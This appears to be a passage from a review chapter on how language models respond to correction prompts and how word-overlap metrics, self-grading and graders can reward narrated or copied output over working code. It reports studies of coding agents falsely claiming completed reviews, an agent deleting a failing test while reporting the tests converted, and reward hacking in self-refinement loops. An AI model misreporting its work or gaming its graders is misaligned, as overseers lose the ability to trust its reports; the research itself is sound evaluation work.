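More recent work has found corrections that improve both executability and correctness. In one experiment in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026), a program checked plans for 60 training problems, found the first invalid action in each faulty plan and turned it into a short note in English. The researchers added the accumulated notes to the prompt and gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, 100 new problems. Valid plans rose from 26 to 63, and plans that reached the goal rose from 19 to 59. When the prompt contained no grid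 representation of the problem, valid plans rose from 4 to 55 and plans that reached the goal rose from 0 to 53.

Nearly all the valid plans in this experiment also succeeded, unlike the household plans. The tasks partly explain the difference, because a program can check exactly whether a plan reaches a defined goal, while people have to judge whether a plan for making breakfast is any good. The notes came from a checker that knew the rules, so the result is weak evidence about corrections a model writes for itself.

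### What might lead a model to answer in prose

#### The prompt looks like conversation

A person who hears "that counted every line, not just the errors" would normally reply, perhaps with an apology or an explanation. A chat model trained on many conversations might do the same, even if a program is waiting for a command.

Some developers write correction prompts that discourage such replies. *SEA-SQL* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that turns questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. If a query fails, the system gives GPT-3.5 the error message and asks it to explain the likely cause. A second prompt includes this explanation and asks the model to correct the query "with no explanation". This prompt ends with SELECT, the first word of most such queries. The model can therefore explain the error before it writes the query, and has little room to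 apologize in the correction itself. GPT-3.5 could still begin with something else, since it answers in a new message and doesn't have to continue from SELECT.

The system repeats this cycle up to ten times. Without the cycle, accuracy on the difficult BIRD benchmark fell from 56.1% to 53.3%. Accuracy on the easier Spider benchmark didn't change, because every query already ran by the time it reached this stage. These figures measure the effect of the whole cycle. Li and colleagues did not test a version that allowed explanations, so the figures don't show how much prose the instruction prevented.

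The same researchers also forbade explanation in their first request for a query, before anything had gone wrong. Models add prose to code even on a first request, as Westenfelder and colleagues found with shell commands. A correction prompt may make this more common, but measuring the effect would require requesting the same command with and without a preceding failure.

#### Training examples contain the habit

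If a model's training examples often answer criticism with an apology and an explanation, the model may learn to do the same. No study seems to have counted such examples or removed them to see what changes.

Models seem to pick up conversational habits from quite small amounts of data, though the evidence is indirect. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on 200 customer-service sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.5. A judging model rated from 1 to 5 how closely Qwen's replies resembled Claude's in style, structure and the way words led to actions. The rating rose from 2.03 to 3.39 after training. Resemblance to DeepSeek R1, which had supplied none of the training data, also rose, from 2.00 to 2.81, so part of the change was probably a general improvement in fluency.

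The trained model's actions changed less evenly. Its agreement with Claude about which optional tools to use rose only from 0.55 to 0.60, but the way it passed results from one tool to the next became almost identical to Claude's (0.73 to 0.99). The experiment doesn't show that models learn to talk like their teachers before they learn to act like them. It also used ordinary customer-service sessions, so it didn't specifically test how models respond to criticism.

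Habits like this can appear without instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both tended to write "Excellent!" or "Perfect!" during these tasks, although nothing in the system prompt told them to. Yang and colleagues suspect that Kimi-K2 picked up the habit from Claude, but they had no direct access to Kimi-K2's training data.

#### The model cannot produce the fix

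A model that can't find an error can still write a fluent description of one. *Self-Corrective Task Planning by Inverse Prompting with Large Language Models* (2025) compared ordinary self-correction prompts with a method that takes the model through explicit reasoning steps. With ordinary prompts, the model often missed errors or gave plausible but wrong feedback. In a ball-moving task, for example, it discussed a ball's location when the problem was the robot's position. Ordinary prompts sometimes needed fewer attempts, but only because the model stopped early without noticing that its plan was wrong.

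Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diff-SQL*, describe two cases in which other material took the place of the answer. They asked models to rewrite slow database queries to run faster while returning the same results. The task was revision rather than correction, because the original queries already worked.

In the first case, the model alternated between analysis, queries and suggestions for the database's structure, and ended with a wrong query. Lin and colleagues describe the output as "contaminated by non-answer material". The database reported a syntax error near "set", a word that is not in the final query, so the evaluation software had probably also sent the database some of the surrounding text.

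In the second case, the model analyzed the query and wrote a command to create an index, a structure that helps a database find rows quickly. The command was probably valid and might have made the original query faster, but the reply didn't contain the new query the task required. A check that tested only whether the output ran could have accepted it.

Replies without a usable query made up at most about a tenth of the failures in this study. About 49% of failures were queries or edits that did not execute, and about 40% were queries that ran but returned different results.

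Long, wavering answers were more common. Lin and colleagues gave each rewrite a combined score for correctness and speed. Answers with fewer than 120 tokens of reasoning averaged 82.1%, and those with more than 451 averaged 51.4%. Many of the long ones repeatedly proposed a query and then replaced it. Kimi-K2-Thinking averaged about eight blocks of SQL per response, from which the software had to pick out the answer, and 43% of its rewrites failed. The researchers suggest that such a model has not settled on a solution. Harder queries probably also lead to longer reasoning, so the length may do little harm.

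Lack of skill can explain why a model describes a fix vaguely or wrongly, but it explains less well why a model gives a false report about work it could have done.

### False reports of finished work

Overclaiming means reporting work as done when it was only partly done or not done at all. Two studies from 2026 measured it in current coding agents, but neither tested correction prompts separately.

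Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave agents five file-review tasks. The agents had to plan a software team's work from its backlog, check a set of mathematical proofs, audit the security of a billing service, review a cloud configuration, and decide whether a payments service was ready for release. Each task's files fit in every model's context window, and the tools worked normally. The prompts asked the agents to say how they had scoped their review and put no pressure on them to lie.

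The test for overclaiming was deliberately lenient. A file counted as opened if a single line unique to it appeared in the output of any tool, even if the agent had only searched for a word. If an agent had not opened every file, a judging model compared its final report with the list of unopened files to determine whether the report falsely claimed a complete review, left the gap unmentioned, or admitted it. The test doesn't require guessing whether the agent meant to deceive anyone.

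Twelve models completed 1,140 runs, 20 for each model on each task, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. The last three columns of the table below cover only runs in which the agent left at least one file unopened.

| Model | Opened every file | Claimed a complete review | Left the gap unmentioned | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
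| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 40% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
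| Qwen3.8 27B | 43% | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| All runs | 32% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, their reports were misleading because they claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Grok 4.6 rarely made a false claim but usually didn't mention the unopened files, whereas Claude Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or claimed to have read everything. More capable models in the Claude and GPT families were no more honest about incomplete reviews than weaker ones.

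The false claims also hid missed defects. Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each task. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, but a user who read their reports would know the review was incomplete.

In another 1,200 runs, the researchers told six of the models either to delegate parts of the review to other agents or to do everything themselves. Delegating made the reviews more complete overall, but when a review was still incomplete, the report was misleading in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

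These rates come from long, demanding reviews, which leave a model much more work to skip than a one-line fix to a shell command does. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections of files with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus.

### Two explanations from training

Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations for overclaiming, neither of which they tested. The first is specification gaming, another name for reward hacking. If the grader used in training sees only the final report, or doesn't check it against the record of what the model did, a convincing summary can score as high as finished work. A report that admits a gap may even score lower, because it looks worse than one that claims the work is complete. In the log file example, a grader that only reads replies might score "Fixed.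 It now counts only the lines with errors" higher than an admission that the model had not run the new command.

There is some evidence that graders have had this effect. OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI attributed to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. Smyth and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback can make a model better at convincing evaluators without making it correspondingly more accurate.

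The second explanation is goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. Suppose the training tasks were easy enough that the model always did the work it reported. The rewards for doing the work and for reporting it would then have been the same, so a model that had learned only to report completion would have behaved perfectly. The difference would appear later, on tasks where doing the work takes much longer than claiming to have done it.

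The two explanations suggest different remedies. If graders credited false reports, they need access to the record of what the model did. If false reports never came up in training, better graders alone would not help, and developers would need to add tasks on which the model is likely to stop early. OpenAI tried something similar after o3, training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for reporting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Perhaps training a model to report that a task is impossible does not teach it to report that a possible task is unfinished.

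### Overclaiming in everyday use

Severe overclaiming seems to be much rarer in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), an analysis for the research organization Transluce, used language-model judges to examine about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. The judges looked for "overselling", which included calling unfinished tasks done, overstating certainty and hiding errors. A case was severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences.

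The judges found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions. The analysis's headline rate of around 2% matches only the public SWE-chat data, and the rate for both sets together is about 1%. Zhang warns against comparing models on these data because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

A model can falsely report a correction instead of making it. In one session, a user wanted an agent to update a set of integration tests, which check whether parts of a program work together. One test kept failing, and the agent deleted it. The agent mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, but in its summary to the user it listed the integration tests as converted, with a check mark. The code compiled and passed an automatic style check, but neither check would have revealed the missing test.

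The two studies' rates are far apart mainly because the studies counted different things. Smyth and colleagues counted every undisclosed gap in tasks that encouraged agents to cut corners. Zhang counted only severe cases, in sessions where the agent may well have finished the work. Smyth and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Tang and colleagues, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.6% of the misaligned episodes in 20,574 coding sessions. That figure can't be compared with either rate because it is a share of only the episodes in which something went wrong.

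Real coding sessions probably contain many correction prompts, since users and test programs often report failures to the agent. Zhang did not separate replies to these prompts from the rest of the session, so the data don't show whether agents oversell more after a correction prompt than after a first request.

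## How word-overlap scores reward text that does not run

In the log file example, a word-overlap scorer can rate the narrated correction (C) above the working `awk` command (D). The result depends on the scoring formula, whether the model has access to the comparison text, and how closely the failed attempt resembles the answer.

### Precision, recall and F1

The simplest formulas count shared tokens. To keep the arithmetic easy, let a token be any string between spaces, so that `-c` and `app.log` are one token each. Let n be the number of tokens in the output, r the number in the comparison text, and m the number they share. Then

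precision = m / n

recall = m / r

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2m / (n + r)

Precision is low when the output contains many words the comparison text lacks, and recall is low when the output leaves out words the comparison text contains. F1 is high only when both are high, and it ignores word order. *SQuAD* (2016), a reading test with more than 100,000 questions, used F1 to score short answers, and researchers still do, for example in *BOS Summary* (2026).

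The hidden answer in the log file example, `grep -c error app.log`, has four tokens. Against it, the four outputs score as follows.

| | Output | Tokens | Shared | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Repeated first attempt | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| B | Copied request | 6 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| C | Narrated correction | 12 | 4 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| D | Working `awk` command | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

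The narration scores highest because it contains every word of the hidden answer, even though two thirds of its words are filler. The working `awk` command scores lowest. It contains "error", but only as part of the token `'/error/{n++}`, which matches nothing in the hidden answer. Splitting the texts at punctuation as well as at spaces raises the command's score slightly, but it still comes last, with 0.43 against 0.56 for the narration.

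A working command that resembles the hidden answer does much better. `cat app.log | grep -c error` scores 0.80 and `grep error app.log | wc -l` scores 0.60, and both print the right count of 7. But `grep -vc error app.log` scores 0.75 even though it counts the 193 lines that do not contain the word, because the score does not depend on what a command prints. The example was built so that the narration would outscore the working command, and choosing a different working command would change the ranking.

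Cleaning the text before comparing it can cause further errors. *SQuAD* and *BOS Summary* both ignore punctuation, which is sensible for answers in English but turns the command option `-c` into the letter `c`. The command `grep c error app.log` would then match the hidden answer perfectly, even though it searches for the letter "c" in two files, `error` and `app.log`.

### How long a narration can be and still win

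Suppose a piece of prose contains all r tokens of the comparison text. Then m equals r, and its F1 is 2r / (n + r). It beats a rival output with score s if

2r / (n + r) > s, which means n < r(2/s − 1).

With a four-token answer, the prose scores higher than the repeated first attempt (s = 2/7) if it has fewer than 24 tokens. It scores higher than the `awk` command if it has fewer than 32 tokens, and higher than the copied request if it has fewer than 16. The narration in the example has 12 tokens, so it scores higher than all three.

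The prose has to be shorter to outscore a rival that shares more words with the hidden answer. It can have at most nine tokens to outscore `grep error app.log | wc -l`, which scores 0.60. "Run grep with -c for error in app.log" has eight and scores 0.67. Prose can never outscore the hidden answer itself, for which s is 1, because it would need fewer than r tokens while containing all r of the answer's tokens.

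Recall alone does not penalize length. The narration scores a perfect 1.00, and a whole manual for `grep` would too if it mentioned `app.log`.

The model can't see the hidden answer, so it has to guess which words to include, and F1 can reward adding a word that is probably wrong. If an extra word has probability q of matching a token not yet matched, adding it changes the expected score from 2m / (n + r) to 2(m + q) / (n + r + 1). This raises the score when q is greater than m / (n + r), which is half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.40, adding any word with more than a one-in-five chance of matching raises the expected score. A sentence can therefore mention `grep`, `awk` and `wc` and get credit for whichever one is right, without having to combine them into a command that works.

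Some studies turn F1 into a yes-or-no label. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which tested whether models recover from corrupted inputs, counted an answer as "repaired" if its F1 was at least 0.5. That threshold may be reasonable for the study's short factual answers. In the log file example, it would count the narration, which scores exactly 0.5, as a repair and the `awk` command as a failure.

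### Formulas that take word order into account

ROUGE-L comes from Lin's *ROUGE*, a 2004 package for scoring summaries. It compares two texts by their longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed.

R = LCS / r

P = LCS / n

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) × R × P / (R + β² × P)

The number β controls how much recall counts relative to precision. With β = 1, ROUGE-L is an F1 score that counts only words appearing in the same order in both texts.

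This doesn't change any of the four scores in the log file example. The narration contains `grep`, `-c`, `error` and `app.log` in the same order as the hidden answer, so it scores 0.50 again. In the summarization contests for which Lin designed the package, β was so large that only recall mattered, which would give the narration 1.00. Another formula in the package counts pairs of words that appear in the same order in both texts, however far apart they are. It gives the narration 0.17, the copied request 0.10 and the other two outputs 0.

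BLEU is stricter, because it counts unbroken sequences of words. Let p₁ be the share of the output's single words that also occur in the comparison text, p₂ the share of its two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. Then

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty, BP, is 1 if the output (length n) is longer than the comparison text (length r) and e^(1 − r/n) otherwise. Without it, a very short output could score well by including only words that are certain to match.

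None of the four outputs shares a two-word sequence with the hidden answer, so they all score 0. This removes the reward for the narration, but also for the working command. Narration is rewarded again if it quotes the command. "I should run grep -c error app.log" can't run, but it has a BLEU score of 0.41 and an F1 of 0.73.

Zeros like these are common when BLEU scores a single short text, so many researchers use a smoothed version. One method adds 1 to both the number of matches and the number of sequences for every sequence length above one word. On the log file, this gives the repeated first attempt 0.35, the `awk` command 0.24, the copied request 0.23 and the narration 0.13. The order now mostly reflects length, since a short output has fewer sequences that could fail to match. The first attempt has only three words, so it contains no four-word sequences, and the smoothing sets its p₄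 to the maximum of 1.

The choice of tokens and smoothing therefore determines which kind of failure a score favors. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025), a survey of models that review and revise code, found that papers rarely described these choices, although they could usually be worked out from the published software.

### When the model can see the comparison text

Suppose nobody has written a correct answer for the log file task, so a program scores the model's revisions by comparing them with the request. This scorer is hypothetical, but the idea is reasonable, since a good answer should relate to the question.

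| Output | F1 against the hidden answer | F1 against the request |
|---|---|---|
| Copied request (B) | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Narrated correction (C) | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| `grep -c error app.log` | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Repeated first attempt (A) | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Working `awk` command (D) | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The two working commands now score lower than the two texts that cannot run. The request is in English, so English text resembles it more than shell commands do.

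When the model can see the comparison text, copying it earns the highest possible score. The number of shared tokens can't exceed the length of either text, so F1 can't exceed 1, and a copy reaches 1. The same is true of ROUGE-L, and of BLEU for texts of at least four words. The model can copy without understanding the task, whereas predicting some of the words in a hidden comparison text usually requires knowing something about the task.

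The harm from copying depends on what text the model can see. Copying the request produces a useless answer. A model that copies the correct command from a critique produces something that works, but its score is then weak evidence of whether it could have found the command itself.

A related problem arises when a model can see the scoring rule. *Specification Self-Correction* (2025) considers flawed rubrics, such as one that accidentally rewards an irrelevant keyword in creative writing. A model that sees this rubric will probably include the keyword. It needs to copy only the part of the rubric that earns points.

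Some designers try to prevent copying by penalizing overlap. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) does this for models that write out their reasoning before answering. The software deletes reasoning sentences that copy the model's own answer before it calculates one part of the reward, then subtracts a penalty that grows with the proportion of such sentences. It treats a shared four-word sequence as strong evidence of copying. On the log file request, this test would catch the copied request but not the narration, which rearranges the same words and shares only the two-word sequence "in app.log" with the request.

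### When the failed attempt is almost the answer

Scoring against a hidden comparison text can still reward copying if the model can see something very similar to that text. In the log file example, the failed attempt shares only one token with the answer. But if a longer program has a 50-token function with one wrong token, copying the function unchanged gives an F1 of 0.98.

*CodeXGLUE* (2021), a collection of programming tests, measured this effect. Its repair task gives a model a faulty Java function and compares the output with the corrected function. The researchers compared the scores of three trained models, of which CodeBERT was the strongest, with those of a baseline that returned the faulty function unchanged. They did this for functions of up to 50 tokens and for functions of 50 to 100 tokens.

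| Method | BLEU, short functions | Exact fixes, short | BLEU, longer functions | Exact fixes, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return the faulty function | 78.06 | 0% | 90.91 | 0% |
| LSTM | 76.76 | 10.0% | 72.08 | 2.5% |
| Transformer | 77.21 | 14.7% | 89.25 | 3.7% |
| CodeBERT | 77.42 | 16.4% | 91.07 | 5.2% |

On short functions, copying the buggy code unchanged earned a higher BLEU score than any of the three models. On longer functions, it beat two of them and came within 0.16 points of the third, CodeBERT. *CodeXGLUE* used exact matches with the reference fix as its main measure for this task, so copying did not win the benchmark.

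The three trained models rank in the same order by BLEU as by exact fixes for both lengths. Only the copying baseline breaks the pattern. This fits the extremal form of Goodhart's law, because returning the input unchanged falls outside the range of real repair attempts. A researcher who compared only genuine repair models would have seen no sign of a problem in these figures.

Copying doesn't always score so well. In *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (2022), models revised code after reading a reviewer's comment. Returning the code unchanged scored 58.75 on BLEU, far below the study's three trained models, which scored 77.03 to 82.61. On *CodeXGLUE*'s Java-to-C# translation task, returning the Java function unchanged scored only 18.54. Copying helps more when the text given to the model is closer to the answer, and it probably helps most when a long output needs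 only a small correction.

Small wrong edits can also score well. *Previously on...* reports an earlier study in which the median score of generated revisions was above 80% on CodeBLEU, a variant of BLEU that also compares the structure of programs. The score was high partly because the original code and the correct revision were already so similar, so a model could change the wrong line and still do well. *StudentSim* (2026) raises the same objection in language learning. It trains models to imitate learners who revise a phrase after a tutor's explanation, and it rejects BLEU because a lightly edited version of the original mistake would score nearly as high as the right correction.

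One way to remove the benefit is to measure the improvement over the input. *Previously on...* describes such a measure, EditProgress:

EditProgress = (k₁ − k₂) / k₁

Here k₁ is the number of edits needed to turn the original code into the correct answer, and k₂ is the number needed to turn the model's output into the correct answer. If the original needs four edits and the output needs three, the model has made 25% progress, while an unchanged copy always scores 0.

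For the log file, an edit is the insertion, deletion or replacement of one token. The first attempt needs three edits to become the hidden answer, so repeating it scores 0. The narration needs eight deletions and scores −1.67, which moves it from first place to last. The `awk` command needs four edits and scores −0.33, the same as the copied request. In this case, EditProgress removes the reward for copying and narration, but it still scores a working command below an unchanged first attempt.

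### Comparing overlap with what programs do

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) compared word overlap with whether programs worked in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced HumanEval. They sampled many programs for each problem from Codex, an early coding model, ran them all on tests, and used BLEU to measure each program's word overlap with a correct solution written by a person. Incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones. The researchers concluded that a better BLEU score might not mean more working programs.

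*VerilogEval* (2023) found the same problem in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Both papers illustrate the result with only a few problems, four from HumanEval and two from *VerilogEval*. They are good evidence that overlap can't reliably separate working programs from broken ones, but they compared real attempts at programs, not prose that describes a program.

Researchers noticed the problem even earlier with shell commands. *NL2Bash* (2018), a collection of commands paired with English descriptions, reported that shared word sequences were a poor measure of whether two commands meant the same thing. It therefore had three freelancers who knew shell scripting judge each command, and took the majority verdict.

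In response, the organizers of a 2020 contest designed an overlap score specifically for commands. It compared which programs a command called, in what order, and with how many options. When Westenfelder and colleagues tested this formula, it recognized only 20% of equivalent pairs, about half as many as BLEU. A formula that compares program names will miss pairs such as the `grep` and `awk` commands for the log file.

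Embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text, worked better than word counts in the same test. Comparing embeddings identified 88% of the equivalent pairs without running any commands. Its overall accuracy was 85%, slightly higher than that of running the commands and comparing the word frequencies of their outputs. But most of the non-equivalent pairs came from unrelated tasks, so a scorer could do well by recognizing the topic, which is the same for a correction and a mere description of it.

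A small example from another task suggests that embeddings can miss decisive differences. In *EzSQL*, Bhardwaj, Ethari and Moirangthem (2024) trained a model to describe database queries in English. One query counted flights from Aberdeen to Ashley, but the model's description reversed the direction. The researchers used an embedding model to compare a few wrong descriptions and their hand-corrected versions with the reference descriptions. The wrong and corrected versions scored almost the same. Token F1 would do no better on this mistake, because "flights from Aberdeen to Ashley" and "flights from Ashley to Aberdeen" contain the same words and so have an F1 of 1.00.

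### Why exact matching is not enough

Exact matching gives credit only to outputs identical to the correct answer. It would reject the narration, the copied request and the repeated first attempt, but it would also reject the `awk` command. In a task with many steps, this can hide a model's ability to recover from mistakes.

In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case. They gave five open-weight models chains of up to eight tool calls. Each tool turned one number into another using constants hidden from the model, which had to pass the result to the next tool. In the main tasks, whether the result was odd or even also determined which tool the model should call next. The scorer compared every call with a single correct sequence.

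After one mistake, the model held a different number from the one in the correct sequence and had no way to work out the correct one. None of the 869 steps after a mistake counted as correct. No model returned to the correct sequence in any of 580 opportunities, though lucky guesses would have produced only about 0.006 returns. A model that corrected itself a fifth of the time would have scored the same as one that never did.

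Noorain and colleagues then rescored the stored outputs, giving credit to any call that continued correctly from the number the model actually had. An earlier mistake now reduced the chance of a correct step by 15% for Llama 3.1 8B and by 32% for ALLaM 2 7B, compared with 100% for both under exact matching. The new estimates are uncertain, with ranges of 2% to 27% and 7% to 50%. The test was also easy in that the model could copy the right argument, a number, from the previous turn.

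Under the new scoring, a high score no longer means that the final result is right, because a model can continue sensibly from a wrong number and still fail the task.

### The closest experiments on corrections

No one seems to have published an experiment that gives models a correction prompt, counts the replies that describe the fix instead of making it, and scores those replies by word overlap. Three recent studies each cover part of this.

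*CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) placed a faulty tool call and the tool's response in a model's history, asked for a corrected call, and compared the tool and arguments with a correct answer. GPT-4o chose the right tool in 86% of cases and gave the right arguments in 80%, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in 78% and 69%. These figures don't separate wrong calls from replies in prose, so they can't show how often models described a fix instead of making one, or how an overlap score would have rated those descriptions.

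*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) measured how often models copy a challenger's answer. It trained models to give an answer, consider the challenger's and then give a final one. The final answer reproduced the challenger's 69% of the time when training did not reward this last step, and between 39% and 42% of the time when it did. The study scored answers by whether they were correct, so copying earned nothing unless the challenger was right.

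Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Similarity Cohort Reasoning in Clinical Text-to-SQL*, asked 22 models to write and refine database queries about hospital patients. They ran the queries and used a judging model with a detailed rubric, but did not compute an overlap score. Computing token F1 on the stored replies from any of these studies would take little effort. Labelling each reply as a working call, a failed call or prose would then allow F1 scores to be compared across the three groups.

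### The case for overlap scores

Overlap scores are easy to compute, while running a model's output can take a lot of work or be dangerous. Westenfelder and colleagues spent more than 100 hours creating and checking their 600 test items. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to delete all empty folders inside a certain directory. Its command did this but then also deleted `/dev/null`, a special file that many programs depend on, which corrupted the test environment. An overlap scorer would have avoided the damage by not running the command. But the command contained every word of the correct answer, so its F1 would have been 0.71, well above the score of the harmless `awk` command in the log file example.

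Partial credit is another advantage. On *SQuAD*, people matched another person's answer exactly 77.0% of the time, but their average F1 was 86.8%. Most of the differences were unimportant, such as "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". That pair gets an F1 of 0.67, which is fairer than 0 because a few extra words usually do little harm in a short factual answer.

Partial credit makes less sense for commands, because one character can reverse the result, as when `-vc` replaces `-c`. It can still be informative if the scoring checks the essential parts first. In Shen and colleagues' rubric, a query that fails a critical requirement scores zero for that whole part of the rubric, so lesser requirements earn partial credit only once the critical ones are met.

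An overlap score might also indicate how much work a person would need to do to fix an output. Naik (2024), in *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness*, examined programs by ten models on two benchmarks. Embedding-based similarity scores correlated weakly (0.16) with whether a program worked but strongly (0.72) with editing effort. This is a good argument for using similarity in a tool that suggests code for a programmer to revise, but a weaker one if nobody will revise the output. It also matters how effort is measured, since the `awk` command needs no edits to work but four to match the hidden answer.

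The strongest reason to use overlap is that sometimes execution isn't an option. A description of a query has no output, and a command that changes a network may be impossible to test safely. Execution can also mislead. If every line in a test file contained "error", `wc -l` and `grep -c` would print the same number, and the failed first attempt would pass. *NL2Bash* notes that no general procedure can decide whether two shell commands are equivalent, so, as *NeurIPS 2020 NLC2CMD Competition* (2021) points out, a check that runs commands is only as good as its tests.

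Giving the scorer more correct answers to compare against makes overlap scores fairer to unusual solutions. *SQuAD* compares each output with several answers and keeps the best score. If the correct answers for the log file also included the `awk` command, it would score 1.00 instead of 0.22. But someone would have to think of each alternative in advance, and the narration would still score 0.50.

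A strict threshold is a more direct way to reject the narration. Westenfelder and colleagues accepted a pair of commands only if its BLEU score was at least 0.75, and 99% of accepted pairs were equivalent. However, the unrelated commands in their test made this easier, and the threshold excluded most of the equivalent pairs. An F1 threshold of 0.75 on the log file would reject the narration, but it would also reject the `awk` command and accept `grep -vc error app.log`, which counts the wrong lines.

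## What happens when a model grades its own revision

A word-overlap formula doesn't measure whether a command works, but a language model that reads the command might be able to judge this. It could recognize that the `awk` command in the log file example counts the right lines, even though the command shares only one token with the hidden answer. Some systems use the same model to write a revision and grade it, so they don't need a second model, a known correct answer or a test environment.

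Self-grading can introduce errors that a formula can't. If the narrated correction in the log file example also ended with "This is correct", its token F1 would fall from 0.50 to 0.42, because the three extra words match nothing in the hidden answer. But a judging model might raise the grade, because it would read those words as a claim about the quality of the work.

### What the grader shares with the writer

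The grader has the same knowledge gaps as the writer, so a model that wrote `wc -l app.log` by mistake may well approve it. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) hypothesizes that any judge without a correct answer to compare with must rely on its own ability to solve the task, so it can grade an answer only by solving the task again.

Models can be very poor judges when they aren't given the correct answer. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judging models on numerical questions about perovskite solar cells. Without the answer key, Qwen3-14B accepted 45.7% of wrong answers and Qwen3-8B accepted 58.0%. Accuracy measured by either judge would have been more than twice the true accuracy.

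In a correction loop, the grader often shares the writer's context as well. Its input may include the same request, failed attempts and critiques, along with its earlier grades.

### Essays that scored higher without getting better

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled test of self-grading, using college application essays. One copy of a model, the judge, scored an essay and suggested improvements, and another copy, the author, rewrote it. The researchers repeated this five times for each of 23 essays by human applicants, first with GPT-3.5 in both roles and then with GPT-4. Judge and author had the same rubric, which covered grammar and punctuation, depth of ideas, vividness of detail, and style. The judge scored each of these from 1 to 10 and also gave an overall score.

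Three kinds of judge scored the drafts:

| Judge | What it saw | Did it influence the drafts? |
|---|---|---|
| Online model | The current draft and earlier rounds of the conversation | yes |
| Offline model | One draft at a time | no |
| People | One draft at a time | no |

The offline and online judges were the same model. The human judges were 23 people who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject. Three of them scored each draft, and nobody saw two drafts from the same series of revisions.

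With GPT-3.5, the online judge and the human judges scored the original essays similarly. The online judge's scores then rose well above the human scores and stayed high, even when the human scores fell in the last round. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human ones. GPT-3.5 could therefore score these drafts much as people did, but it stopped doing so when it took part in the revision.

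The online and human scores both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For the other three criteria, human scores leveled off after one revision or fell in the last few. Grammar may be the safest of the four for a model to grade itself on because it has the clearest rules.

This is in-context reward hacking, which arises from feedback in the prompt without changing the model's weights. Another 2024 study, which Pan and colleagues cite, found that repeatedly rewriting tweets to attract more engagement also made them more toxic. The toxicity was a side effect, whereas in the essay experiment the score and the human ratings were supposed to measure the same thing.

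#### The effect of shared context

Pan and colleagues also varied how much of the conversation the judge and the author could see. Each independently saw either one or three earlier rounds, which gave four combinations and 92 sequences of drafts per model. With GPT-3.5, online and human scores clearly diverged when judge and author saw the same number of rounds, and diverged more when both saw three instead of one. When one saw more than the other, the gap between the scores was not statistically significant.

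The effect appeared when the judge and author had equal histories of one round each, but not when one had seen one round and the other three. The total amount of context can't explain this, since the second pair had more. The judge rewarding the author for following its advice isn't a sufficient explanation either, because the judge saw at least one earlier round in every combination.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the judge and author come to misread the rubric in the same way, because they are the same model and their prompts become more alike. The author then makes changes that the judge wrongly counts as improvements. The offline judge was also GPT-3.5 and its scores did not inflate, which suggests that sharing a model is not enough to cause this. But each combination involved only 23 essays, so a smaller gap may have gone undetected when the histories were unequal.

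GPT-4 showed a weaker effect. Its online scores were still too high, but the human scores for later drafts also rose. Stronger models might be less prone to the problem, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

### When the self-grade becomes the reward

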